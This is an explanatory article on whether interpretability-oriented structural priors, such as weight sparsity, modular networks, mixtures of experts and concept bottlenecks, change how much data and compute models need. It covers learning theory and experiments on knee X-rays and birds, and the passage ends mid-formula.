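# Do structural priors that make models legible speed up or slow down learning?

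## What structural priors, legibility and learning speed mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights connect simple units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. The neurons' values for a given input are the network's activations. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The result is a program that nobody wrote by hand and that people usually can't read.

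Some researchers try to deal with the unreadability before training starts by imposing a structural prior, which is a restriction on the model's architecture or training that favours some solutions over others. Much of the literature calls this an "inductive bias". A model is legible, or more commonly "interpretable", if its design lets people identify what its parts compute. The open question is whether a legible model needs more data and computation than an ordinary one to become equally good, or less.

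If legible models learn slowly, companies have a reason not to build them. If they learn quickly, companies will want them, but research on legibility will also speed up AI in general. That worries people who favour differential progress, the idea that safety-relevant technology should advance faster than technology that creates risks.

### A tax, or an artefact

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally takes complex methods, and that simple, readable functions predict less well. Many people in machine learning still assume something similar. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability is "often treated as a tax on capability" and try to show that it isn't one. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further and call the trade-off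 "an artefact of model design". They derive conditions under which a model can meet their definition of interpretability and keep its full expressive power, and they report that language models built to those conditions match opaque equivalents.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses one of Breiman's own observations to argue against him. Breiman had noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin, who once had to predict which New York manholes would catch fire, argues that complicated models do badly on new cases when outcomes are partly random. The analyst then chooses from a smaller class of functions, and a larger share of that class turns out to be about equally good. Among so many good models, some are probably simple. Rudin acknowledges that the argument weakens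 when there is little noise, as in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language. So even the best-known case against the trade-off does not cover language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), a survey of legible designs for such models, treats it as an open question when these designs "improve or hinder learning".

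### Three kinds of built-in structure

Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a small weight-sparse language model on Python code. To choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, the model uses one neuron that detects a quotation mark, another that registers which kind it is, and one component that copies the kind forward to the end of the string. A small part of a network that is responsible for one behaviour, as here, is called a circuit.

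Modularity means dividing a model's work among separate blocks. An example from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) is a language model with some neurons reserved for German and others for Harry Potter. Neither block has to run when the model processes a scientific paper in French, and someone who wants to know how the model handles German knows where to look. Whether trained models divide their work this conveniently is an empirical question.

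Concept supervision trains a model to predict intermediate concepts that people have named, as well as the final answer. The strictest form is the concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. A fruit classifier with this layer first scores the picture for "round" and "small", then predicts "apple" from those scores alone. In symbols, an input $x$ becomes a list of concept scores $c = \phi(x)$, and the scores become the answer $y = \psi(c)$. Training minimises the concept error and the answer error together, so it requires labels for both.

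A few concepts rarely cover everything relevant, so designers often add a side channel for the rest. Without one, and sometimes even with one, the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called leakage. If the "round" score is 0.91 for red fruit and 0.93 for green fruit, the classifier can use it to distinguish colour, and the label "round" no longer accurately describes what the score does.

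### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, dense network, nearly every weight is nonzero. Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models take as input.) A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept.

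The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is in French", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that was given five features to store in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

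Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference. Readings along the directions of the two far corners give about −0.81. A nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero removes those, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well, though this also shrinks the true signal a little. This works as long as two features seldom occur together. Language has many rare features, so a language model has much to gain from packing them this way.

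Superposition is the main reason to expect legible models to perform worse at a given size. If it lets a small network represent as many features as a larger one, a network that gives each feature its own neuron must either be larger or represent fewer features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that in toy models with strong superposition, error falls smoothly as the network gets wider, close to a power law, whatever the frequencies of the features. With weak superposition, error follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do too. Forbidding superposition could therefore change how much a model gains from growing, as well as how well it performs at a given size.

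Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also look polysemantic when features have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. The features are then rotated rather than overcrowded, so lining them up with the neurons should in principle have little downside. It is unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from rotation alone.

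### Mixtures of experts, and three things called sparsity

Elhage and colleagues also suggested a way around the expense. They argued that superposition saves neurons, but developers pay for arithmetic. A model that skips the neurons an input does not need could have many more neurons for the same amount of arithmetic, so it would have less reason to represent several features with the same neuron.

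The best-known design of this type is the mixture of experts (MoE). It replaces a block of the network with $n$ smaller subnetworks, the experts $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In the form that *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) sets out, the router multiplies the token's current activations $h$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, $z = W_r h$. It keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, turns their scores into shares that add up to 1, and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions:

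$$g_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j \in T} \exp(z_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, f_i(h).$$

With $k = 2$ and winning scores of 2 and 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other experts do not run. If there are eight experts of 100 million weights each, the layer stores 800 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) but has only 200 million active parameters, the ones it uses on a given token. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that such a model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly. The penalty is meant to improve efficiency and does not push the router to sort tokens in a way that people would find meaningful.

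People call both MoE models and weight-sparse models "sparse", which causes confusion. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. With weight sparsity of one in a thousand, only 1,000 of those weights are nonzero, about one per neuron, and they are the same weights for every input. With activation sparsity of one in four, 250 neurons have nonzero values on any given input. Which 250 varies with the input, and all million weights may be in use. With expert sparsity, the layer is split into blocks, for example ten blocks of 100 neurons, and only one block runs per token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, whose sparsest models have roughly the weight and activation sparsity in this example, classify MoE models as weight-dense because almost none of their weights are zero.

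The distinction affects how much compute training takes. Computer chips multiply large solid blocks of numbers efficiently, and skipping a whole expert saves substantial compute. Zeros scattered through a matrix save almost none without specialised software, which is partly why weight-sparse models take so much compute to train.

### Fewer examples or less computation

"Learning faster" can mean reaching a given performance with fewer training examples or tokens (sample efficiency) or with less training computation (compute efficiency). *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (Romero, 2024) gives cases where a model is efficient in one sense but not the other.

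Romero starts from the most successful structural prior in image recognition, the convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. A fully connected layer has to learn to recognise an edge separately in each position, which takes on the order of N² times as many examples as a convolution needs for an image of N by N pixels. Romero then studies networks that build in further symmetries, such as rotation. These networks needed less data and fewer parameters, but more computation. For example, a layer that applies each filter in four orientations can recognise a shape lying on its side even if none appeared in training, but it does about four times as much filtering per image. If it needs only a third as many examples, training still takes about 1.33 times as much computation.

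Mixtures of experts, by contrast, save compute but not samples, at least according to the title of *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026). Outside neural networks, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared ordinary decision trees with smaller, more readable trees built by an optimising search algorithm. The readable trees took up to a hundred times as long to compute from the same data.

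Convolutions show that restricting a network can greatly speed up learning. They help because they encode a fact about images, that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, but they don't make the network legible. A rule that every neuron must mean something to a person is based on what people can understand, so it may suit the data but isn't guaranteed to.

### The cost ratio

The resource ratio puts results reported in different units on a common scale. It is the data or compute that a legible model needs, divided by what an ordinary model needs to reach the same performance. A ratio above 1 means the legible model learns more slowly, and a ratio below 1 means it learns faster. The rotation example has a data ratio of 0.33 and a compute ratio of 1.33.

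Most experiments on language models do not report this number. They train two models on the same budget and report the difference in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Converting one into the other takes a scaling law, an empirical rule for how loss falls as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.06, and the legible model's loss is 3% higher. To catch up it needs compute multiplied by a factor $f$ such that

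$$f^{-0.06} = \frac{1}{1.03}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 1.03^{1/0.06} \approx 1.6.$$

A gap that looks like a rounding error is a bill 60% higher. Because the exponent is so small, the factor climbs steeply: a 1% gap costs about 1.2 times the compute and a 10% gap nearly 5 times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a conversion of this sort for GPT-4. When researchers replaced some of its internal activations with a more readable approximation, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, a factor of ten. (They added the approximation after training, so this is the price of an imperfect translation and says nothing about structural priors.)

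The calculation assumes that the legible model improves with compute at the same rate as the ordinary one, though this assumption often goes unstated. If the legible model improves more slowly, the ratio of the compute it needs to the compute the ordinary model needs grows with scale, and a small experiment underestimates the ratio for a large model. Some loss is also unavoidable, because text is not fully predictable. Scaling laws that account for this include a minimum loss, and closing the same gap in loss takes far more compute near that minimum.

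### What makes a comparison fair

The cleanest evidence comes from a matched control, which is the same model trained on the same data with the same budget but without the structural prior. Comparing a legible model with whatever other models are available mixes the effect of the prior with differences in data, tuning and engineering skill. Because the prior may also change which model size is best, experimenters can run an IsoFLOP sweep, in which they train several sizes of each design with the same amount of compute and compare the best loss each design reaches. For mixtures of experts, the result can depend on which parameter count is matched, because a model with 800 million stored and 200 million active parameters could reasonably be compared with a dense model of either size.

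A fair comparison also requires equal effort on the legible model and its competitor. Rudin recalls tables of tiny gains that came partly from slightly different preprocessing for the competing methods, or from repeating runs until the wanted result appeared. Putting too little effort into the legible model is just as misleading. Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction, but he was grading the trees that his 1984 algorithm could find, and Rudin points out that modern search methods find better ones.

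Labeling costs are easy to overlook. A model that gets ten concept labels with each picture receives far more information per picture than a model trained without them, so even if it needs fewer pictures, it may save nothing once the annotators are paid. Machines can do the labeling instead, but this takes compute. Madsen and colleagues used an automated system to label over a trillion tokens of text for Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer.

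Finally, a model described as legible must actually be legible. A model with a heavily leaking concept layer may match an ordinary network because it is effectively one. Sharkey and colleagues observe that many attempts to train readable activations have performed uncompetitively and also allowed superposition to return. There is no agreed measure of legibility. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections in a circuit, while Madsen and colleagues check, among other things, how well the model predicts its named concepts. A cost ratio of 1.6 under one of these measures can't be applied to the other.

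## Theory of when built-in structure reduces the examples needed

Learning theory makes precise the intuition that a restricted learner can get by with less data. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at most about

$$n = \frac{\ln|\mathcal F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

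examples, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates. A structural prior removes candidates. Because of the logarithm, cutting the list from a billion to a thousand shrinks the first term by two thirds. The formula assumes, however, that the correct rule is still on the list.

### Driving in parts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued that a system divided into meaningful parts can need far fewer examples. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and compared two ways of building a self-driving car. End-to-end training uses a single network to turn video and radar signals into steering and acceleration. The other approach, which they call semantic abstraction, splits the job into parts with a clear meaning, such as detecting vehicles, detecting lanes and deciding when to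 brake.

Their calculation mostly concerns testing a finished system. Distinguishing a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ from one of $2\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, because even at the higher rate the first failure appears after $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples on average. If the target is one failure in a billion, that average is 500 million examples. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

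With separate parts, a crash may require several things to go wrong at once. For instance, the camera system misses a vehicle, the radar system misses it too, and the vehicle is directly ahead. Call these events $z_1, \dots, z_T$, and suppose that the earlier events raise the probability of each later one by at most a factor $c$. Then

$$P[\text{crash}] \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t].$$

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and $c = 1.1$, the bound on the failure rate is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their lemma, this bound holds with 99% confidence if none of the three events occurs in about 23 million random examples. Checking the same failure rate end to end would take around $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ examples. The gap grows exponentially with the number of events that must coincide.

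The reduction in examples depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail almost independently, and 23 million examples can't confirm it because joint failures are too rare to show up. Suppose the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses. Then $c$ is 100,000, and the two sensors fail together once in 10 million cases instead of about once in a trillion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system detects vehicles in dangerous positions at least as reliably as others, arguing that such vehicles are close. Finally, they assume that the car almost never fails while all its parts are working. This means assuming that it almost never fails because of something the designers forgot to make a part for.

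The saving comes largely from redundancy, which two opaque networks with different sensors could also provide. Giving each part a meaning lets engineers count its failures separately, but it also requires labels for each part, which end-to-end training does not need.

### Learning from labelled steps

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) set up a more general comparison in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A rule reads a string of symbols and appends one symbol, and after $T$ applications the last symbol is the answer. This is a simplified picture of a language model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. An end-to-end learner sees only questions and answers, while a step-supervised learner also sees every symbol in between. Step supervision resembles concept supervision in the ideal case where the labelled intermediate values are exactly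 the ones the correct procedure uses.

Since the list of candidate rules may be infinite, the theory measures its richness by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, "answer yes above some threshold" rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the number 3 "yes" and the number 5 "no". For ordinary one-step learning, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$.

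An end-to-end learner may need up to about $T$ times as many examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues construct classes of rules for which this is unavoidable. With fewer than $dT/2$ examples, any learner will probably still be wrong at least a quarter of the time on some rule in the class. For $d = 10$ and $T = 100$, that threshold is 500 examples. When the learner sees the steps, the factor $T$ shrinks to $\log T$. This is because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of strings the learner must account for. A learner that sees only answers must account for every string the hidden steps could have produced, which is about $2^T$ strings for $T$ binary steps, while a learner that sees the steps has only $T$ known strings per example.

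Work in 2026 removed even the logarithm. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with labelled steps the number of examples need not depend on $T$, though their bound has another factor that can be very large. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, showed that learning the whole chain takes no more examples than the standard rate for learning a single step, but the algorithm is impractical. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the optimal rate for binary symbols with a simple algorithm, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at every step. The vote succeeds as long as most predictors are right at each step, even if different ones are wrong at different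 steps. Eighteen predictors are enough for 1,000 steps at 99% confidence.

The factor of $T$ is a worst case. Hanneke and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for end-to-end learning can stay constant as $T$ grows, rise in proportion to $T$, or rise at essentially any rate in between, depending on the class of rules. If the list of candidates is finite, the formula at the start of this section applies with or without labelled steps. The benefit also depends on which steps are labelled. *CoT Information* (2025) replaces the error rate $\varepsilon$ in the denominator with a measure of how much information the steps give about the correct rule. Steps that only copy out the question would give none.

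Another limitation for concept models is that these results rely on the same rule operating at every step, so that each step is a further example of it. The earlier *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) allows a different rule at each step, and the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to $T$ even when every step is labelled. A concept bottleneck is closer to this second case because it uses one rule to compute concepts from the input and another to compute the answer from the concepts.

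Labelled steps reduce computation more dependably than they reduce the number of examples needed. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues studied rules that add up weighted bits and output 1 if the total passes a threshold. When the steps are visible, finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. No algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless some standard assumptions in cryptography are false. The answers do contain enough information to learn the rules, and it is an open question whether seeing the steps reduces the number of examples needed.

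### The parity of ten hidden bits

A small puzzle separates the two kinds of difficulty. The learner gets random 30-bit strings, each labeled with the parity of the bits at the same 10 secret positions, and has to find those positions. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

There are 30,045,015 possible sets. A wrong set gives the right answer for a random string exactly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. Since $2^{25}$ is about 33.6 million, about 25 examples suffice in principle, and 32 identify the right set with more than 99% probability. The puzzle therefore needs few examples, but a learner that works by elimination has 30 million candidates to check.

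Now add labels for the running parity. The first label is the parity of two of the hidden bits, the next one includes a third hidden bit, and so on up to the ninth label, which is the answer. There are 435 pairs that could explain the first label. Each later label brings in one new position, out of 28 remaining, then 27, and eventually 21. The learner checks

$$435 + (28 + 27 + \dots + 21) = 631$$

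candidates, nearly 48,000 times fewer. The number of examples falls much less, from 32 to 16 at the same level of confidence, so the data ratio is 0.5. Those 16 examples also come with nine labels each, or 144 in total, compared with 32 labels before. A developer who pays by the label would spend 4.5 times as much on data, but would avoid nearly all of the search.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, is a better way to solve the unlabelled puzzle than ruling out candidate sets. Each example is an equation with 30 unknowns, one per position, representing whether that position belongs to the set. The method finds the answer from a little over 30 examples in roughly $30^3 = 27{,}000$ operations. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that this works because the method can combine examples freely. Ordinary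 neural network training instead uses the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, averaged over examples. For parity, this average carries almost no information. A guess with nine correct positions and one wrong one is right half the time, exactly like a guess with none correct, so the network gets no signal that it is closer to the answer.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that, for a broad range of networks, gradient descent without labelled steps needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than chance. It also proves that a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) can learn the task efficiently when the steps are labelled. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) finds that the training needed without labels grows like the number of positions raised to the power of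 the number of hidden positions. Noise makes the task harder, because a few false equations are enough to spoil Gaussian elimination. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that with even slight noise, every algorithm needs an amount of computation that grows in this general way.

Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, tested the labelled version on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network learned the parity of hidden sets of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100 from examples that correctly labelled the running parity at every step. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the size of the hidden set when the steps always added its bits in the same order, but grew almost in proportion to that size when every example used a random order.

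They also proved that, for the threshold rules, learning from two sources combined can be as hard as breaking certain forms of encryption, even if the sources always agree on the answer and each uses steps that are easy to learn alone. This can happen when the questions are divided between the sources according to a pattern that is itself hard to learn. If something similar holds for concept labels, they could lose much of their computational benefit when annotators break the problem down differently, even if all the annotators are correct.

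### Paying by the label

In the general theory, step supervision's worst-case advantage also disappears when we count labels instead of examples. An end-to-end learner uses about $dT$ examples with one label each, and a step-supervised learner uses about $d$ examples with $T$ labels each, so both use about $dT$ labels.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that a learner can do much better by choosing which steps to have labelled. Their tasks involve a state that changes with each input, such as the position of a clock hand after a long series of moves. The learner can request the state at any point, and each request uses one label. The learner cuts long sequences into short pieces, trains several models on the pieces, combines them by voting to make errors rare, and then chains the predictions together. If a sequence has 100 pieces and the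 prediction for each piece fails at most 1 time in 400, the whole chain fails at most a quarter of the time, and further voting lowers that rate.

Cutting sequences once reduces the factor $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, so the factor for a task with 10,000 steps falls to about 100. Cutting the pieces repeatedly eventually brings the factor below any fixed power of $T$. A few well-placed labels can therefore replace a complete set. But the proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, that nothing is random, and that a label for a late step takes no more effort to get than one for an early step. The last assumption fails if human annotators have to work through the whole sequence to find the state.

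### Modules without labels

Modular networks are meant to save examples through their wiring alone. A learner that maps a function of six numbers by trying ten values of each has to try a million combinations. If it knows that the function is a sum of six separate functions, one for each number, about 60 trials are enough.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theory of networks. In its model, the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the task's inputs vary, while the number a modular network needs can stay the same. The result covers tasks that are sums of modules, each of which reads only a few combinations of the inputs, and networks with the same form. To make the mathematics tractable, the model also treats a network's output as a linear function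 of its weights, which is only an approximation for real networks.

Experiments by Boopathy and colleagues show that, as with parity, a network may be able to represent the solution and have enough data to identify it, but training may still not find it. On a task made of summed sine waves, an ordinarily trained modular network needed more data than an undivided one, although its structure matched the task. It did better only after they used the training data to align each module with a suitable combination of inputs before the main training. Even then, tasks of higher dimension took more examples. In a variant where each module responded to the distance from some point, the modular network did better even with ordinary training, with a test loss of 0.56 against 1.30 for the undivided network, and the preparatory step lowered its loss to 0.39.

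Mixtures of experts choose their modules anew for each token. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a bound on their error after training on $n$ examples:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; N^{-2\beta/q} + \frac{N}{n} + \frac{L\,\ell\,k\,\ln(eM/k)}{n}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, $q$ is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the target function is. The first term is the error from the network being too small to express the target exactly, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the error from estimating the weights with limited data, and it grows with $N$. The third is the error added by having to learn the routing, for $L$ layers, sequences of $\ell$ tokens, and $k$ active experts out of $M$.

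If we ignore the routing term and choose the best $N$, the error falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+q)}$. When $\beta = 2$ and $q = 8$, halving the error takes eight times the data. The exponent is the same for a dense network, so the bound gives no reason to expect a faster learning rate from experts. The routing term looks small. For 32 layers, 1,000 tokens and two active experts out of 64, its numerator is about 286,000, or 0.03% of a billion active parameters.

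The second term may be too small. The proof holds the routing fixed and counts only the active weights, but different tokens activate different experts, and training has to set the weights of all of them. Suppose the router gives each of 64 topics its own expert. Each expert then learns from only a sixty-fourth of the data, so the estimation error should depend on the number of stored parameters rather than active ones. In the example with two active experts out of 64, that would make the experts' share of the second term 32 times larger. Mixtures of experts would still save computation, but the bound would no longer show that they need as little data as a dense network with the same number of active parameters. The bound also applies equally to experts whose division of labour makes no sense to people.

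### What superposition saves

The argument for the other side is about capacity. A space with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at exact right angles, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network without superposition can't use these overlapping directions, so it has to get the extra capacity some other way.

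*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how many more weights a model can have when its connections are written out separately. The model has 2.9 million parameters, and its parts communicate through a channel with 256 dimensions. The researchers replaced some of its hard-to-read internals with 4,096 more readable features, then gave every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs its own weight. This produced about 331 million weights, many of them by-products of compressing the connections into 256 dimensions. For example, a large weight from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

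Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But even the remaining 15% come to about 50 million weights, 17 times the size of the original model. This is an estimate for one tiny model, translated after training. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections, and a model that was legible from the start might learn a different solution. Still, the original model seems to hold a great deal that would take up far more space in readable form.

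A wider network does not necessarily need many more examples. For threshold rules that may use any $s$ out of $w$ inputs, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues show that the number of examples grows roughly as $s^2 + s\log w$, while their general bound for rules that may use all the inputs can be as high as $w^2$. With $s = 10$ and $w = 1{,}000$, that is about 200 against a million, leaving out constant factors. Doubling the number of inputs to 2,000 adds just 10 to the first figure and quadruples the second. So a very wide network with few connections could have a data ratio below 1 and a compute ratio well above 1, provided that a rule with few connections fits the task and training can find it. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding the hidden parity, for example, even though it uses only 10 of 30 inputs.

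### Whether the structure fits the task

The two arguments make different assumptions about the task, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the imposed structure matches the task, the learner has fewer wrong rules to eliminate and loses nothing. If it doesn't match, the restricted network needs more of the permitted parts to express the correct rule, or cannot express it at all.

In the parity puzzle, suppose someone tells the learner that all ten hidden positions are among the first 15. That leaves 3,003 possible sets, so 12 examples suffice in principle instead of 25. But if even one hidden position lies outside the first 15, every remaining candidate is wrong half the time, and no amount of data will help.

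Drivers and engineers already describe roads in terms of vehicles, lanes and pedestrians, so a self-driving system built from those concepts has a fair chance of fitting its task. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for predicting the next word of arbitrary text. We can't tell from the theory how well human concepts fit such a task, so we have to find out by experiment.

A designer who is unsure whether a restriction is right can make it a preference instead. In the puzzle, the learner could give half of its initial confidence to the 3,003 favoured sets and spread the other half over all 30 million. Under a rule in *CoT Information*, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of one over the initial confidence in the correct answer. The learner would need about 13 examples if the hint is true and about 26 if it is false, compared with about 25 without the hint. A side channel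 next to a concept layer is a similar hedge, but what the model sends through it has no human-readable name.

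## Small controlled experiments with labelled concepts

Most experiments on whether human concepts speed up learning have used pictures, because radiologists and birdwatchers already have lists of what they look for. Concept-based classifiers from around 2009 soon fell behind end-to-end networks, which gave many researchers the impression that concepts reduce accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and most later work starts from their design.

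### How a concept bottleneck learns

In a network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. They penalise any difference between each neuron's output and its concept's label. The part of the network up to that layer, $g$, scores the X-ray $x$ for each concept, and the part after it, $f$, turns the scores into a grade.

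Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the concept loss and the grade loss. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from X-rays, while $f$ learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own concept labels. The two parts only meet once training is over. Sequential training teaches $g$ in the same way but then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included, so $f$ can learn to rely less on concepts that $g$ judges badly. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

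$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the grade, $L_C$ is the loss on each concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. Koh and colleagues used that network, which they call the standard model, as their control.

A bottleneck also lets people correct the model while it is in use, which is called intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the score and get a new grade. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Intervention needs an expert for every new image, so it doesn't count as faster learning.

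### Knee X-rays and birds

The X-ray dataset has 36,369 images, each labelled with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten concepts. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The errors after training on all the data were as follows, with the X-ray figure given as root mean square error in grades.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
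|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard one. On birds, the independent and sequential models were clearly worse, and joint training closed nearly two thirds of the gap.

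Koh and colleagues then retrained the models on random subsets of the data. With about 25% of the X-rays, the sequential model performed about as well as the standard model with all of them, a data ratio of 0.25. The compute ratio was probably similar, since the networks are nearly the same size and a pass over a quarter of the images takes a quarter of the compute. On birds, the standard and joint models beat the other two at every data size, and the joint model slightly outperformed the standard one when data were scarce.

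Two details of the method limit how far these ratios generalise. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the ratios cover only the last stage of training. Koh and colleagues also reused the training settings that worked best on the full data instead of searching again for each subset, which may have suited some models better than others.

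The multitask model in the last row is an ordinary network that also predicts the concepts, but its final answer doesn't have to pass through them. Comparing it with the other models therefore separates the effect of the extra labels from that of the legible structure. On birds, the labels lowered the error by 1.3 percentage points, and forcing predictions through a jointly trained bottleneck then raised it by 3.7. On X-rays, the sequential model's lead over the multitask model is small enough to be chance variation between training runs, so the extra labels may account for most of the gain. The experiment with smaller datasets compared the bottlenecks only with the standard model, so it can't show whether a multitask network would also have needed only a quarter of the images.

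### Why the two tasks came out differently

Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts directly when they assign the grade, so the structure fits the task almost by definition. Koh and colleagues also adjusted the task to fit the concepts. The medical study that supplied the data assessed most of the concepts only in participants who had arthritis of at least grade 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in either knee at any visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. This left most X-rays with grades 0 and 1 with indistinguishable concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades. A standard model might have learned to tell those grades apart, but a bottleneck model would have had little chance of doing so.

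Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, found that a simple classifier given the true bird attribute labels always identifies the right species, so the attributes are complete in that sense. Reading them from a photograph is harder, since the tail, for example, may be hidden. The sequential model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 per photograph, which can be enough to confuse similar species.

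The bird labels also contain less information than they seem to. The original crowdworkers often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. Anyone who knows the species in a photograph can therefore look up its attribute labels in a table of 200 species by 112 attributes. In the X-ray data, by contrast, two images with the same grade can have different concepts, so each new image's concept labels add information beyond its grade.

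Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the concepts are a linear function of $d$ input numbers plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of $k$ concepts plus noise. They compared the excess error of each model, meaning its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With a lot of data,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

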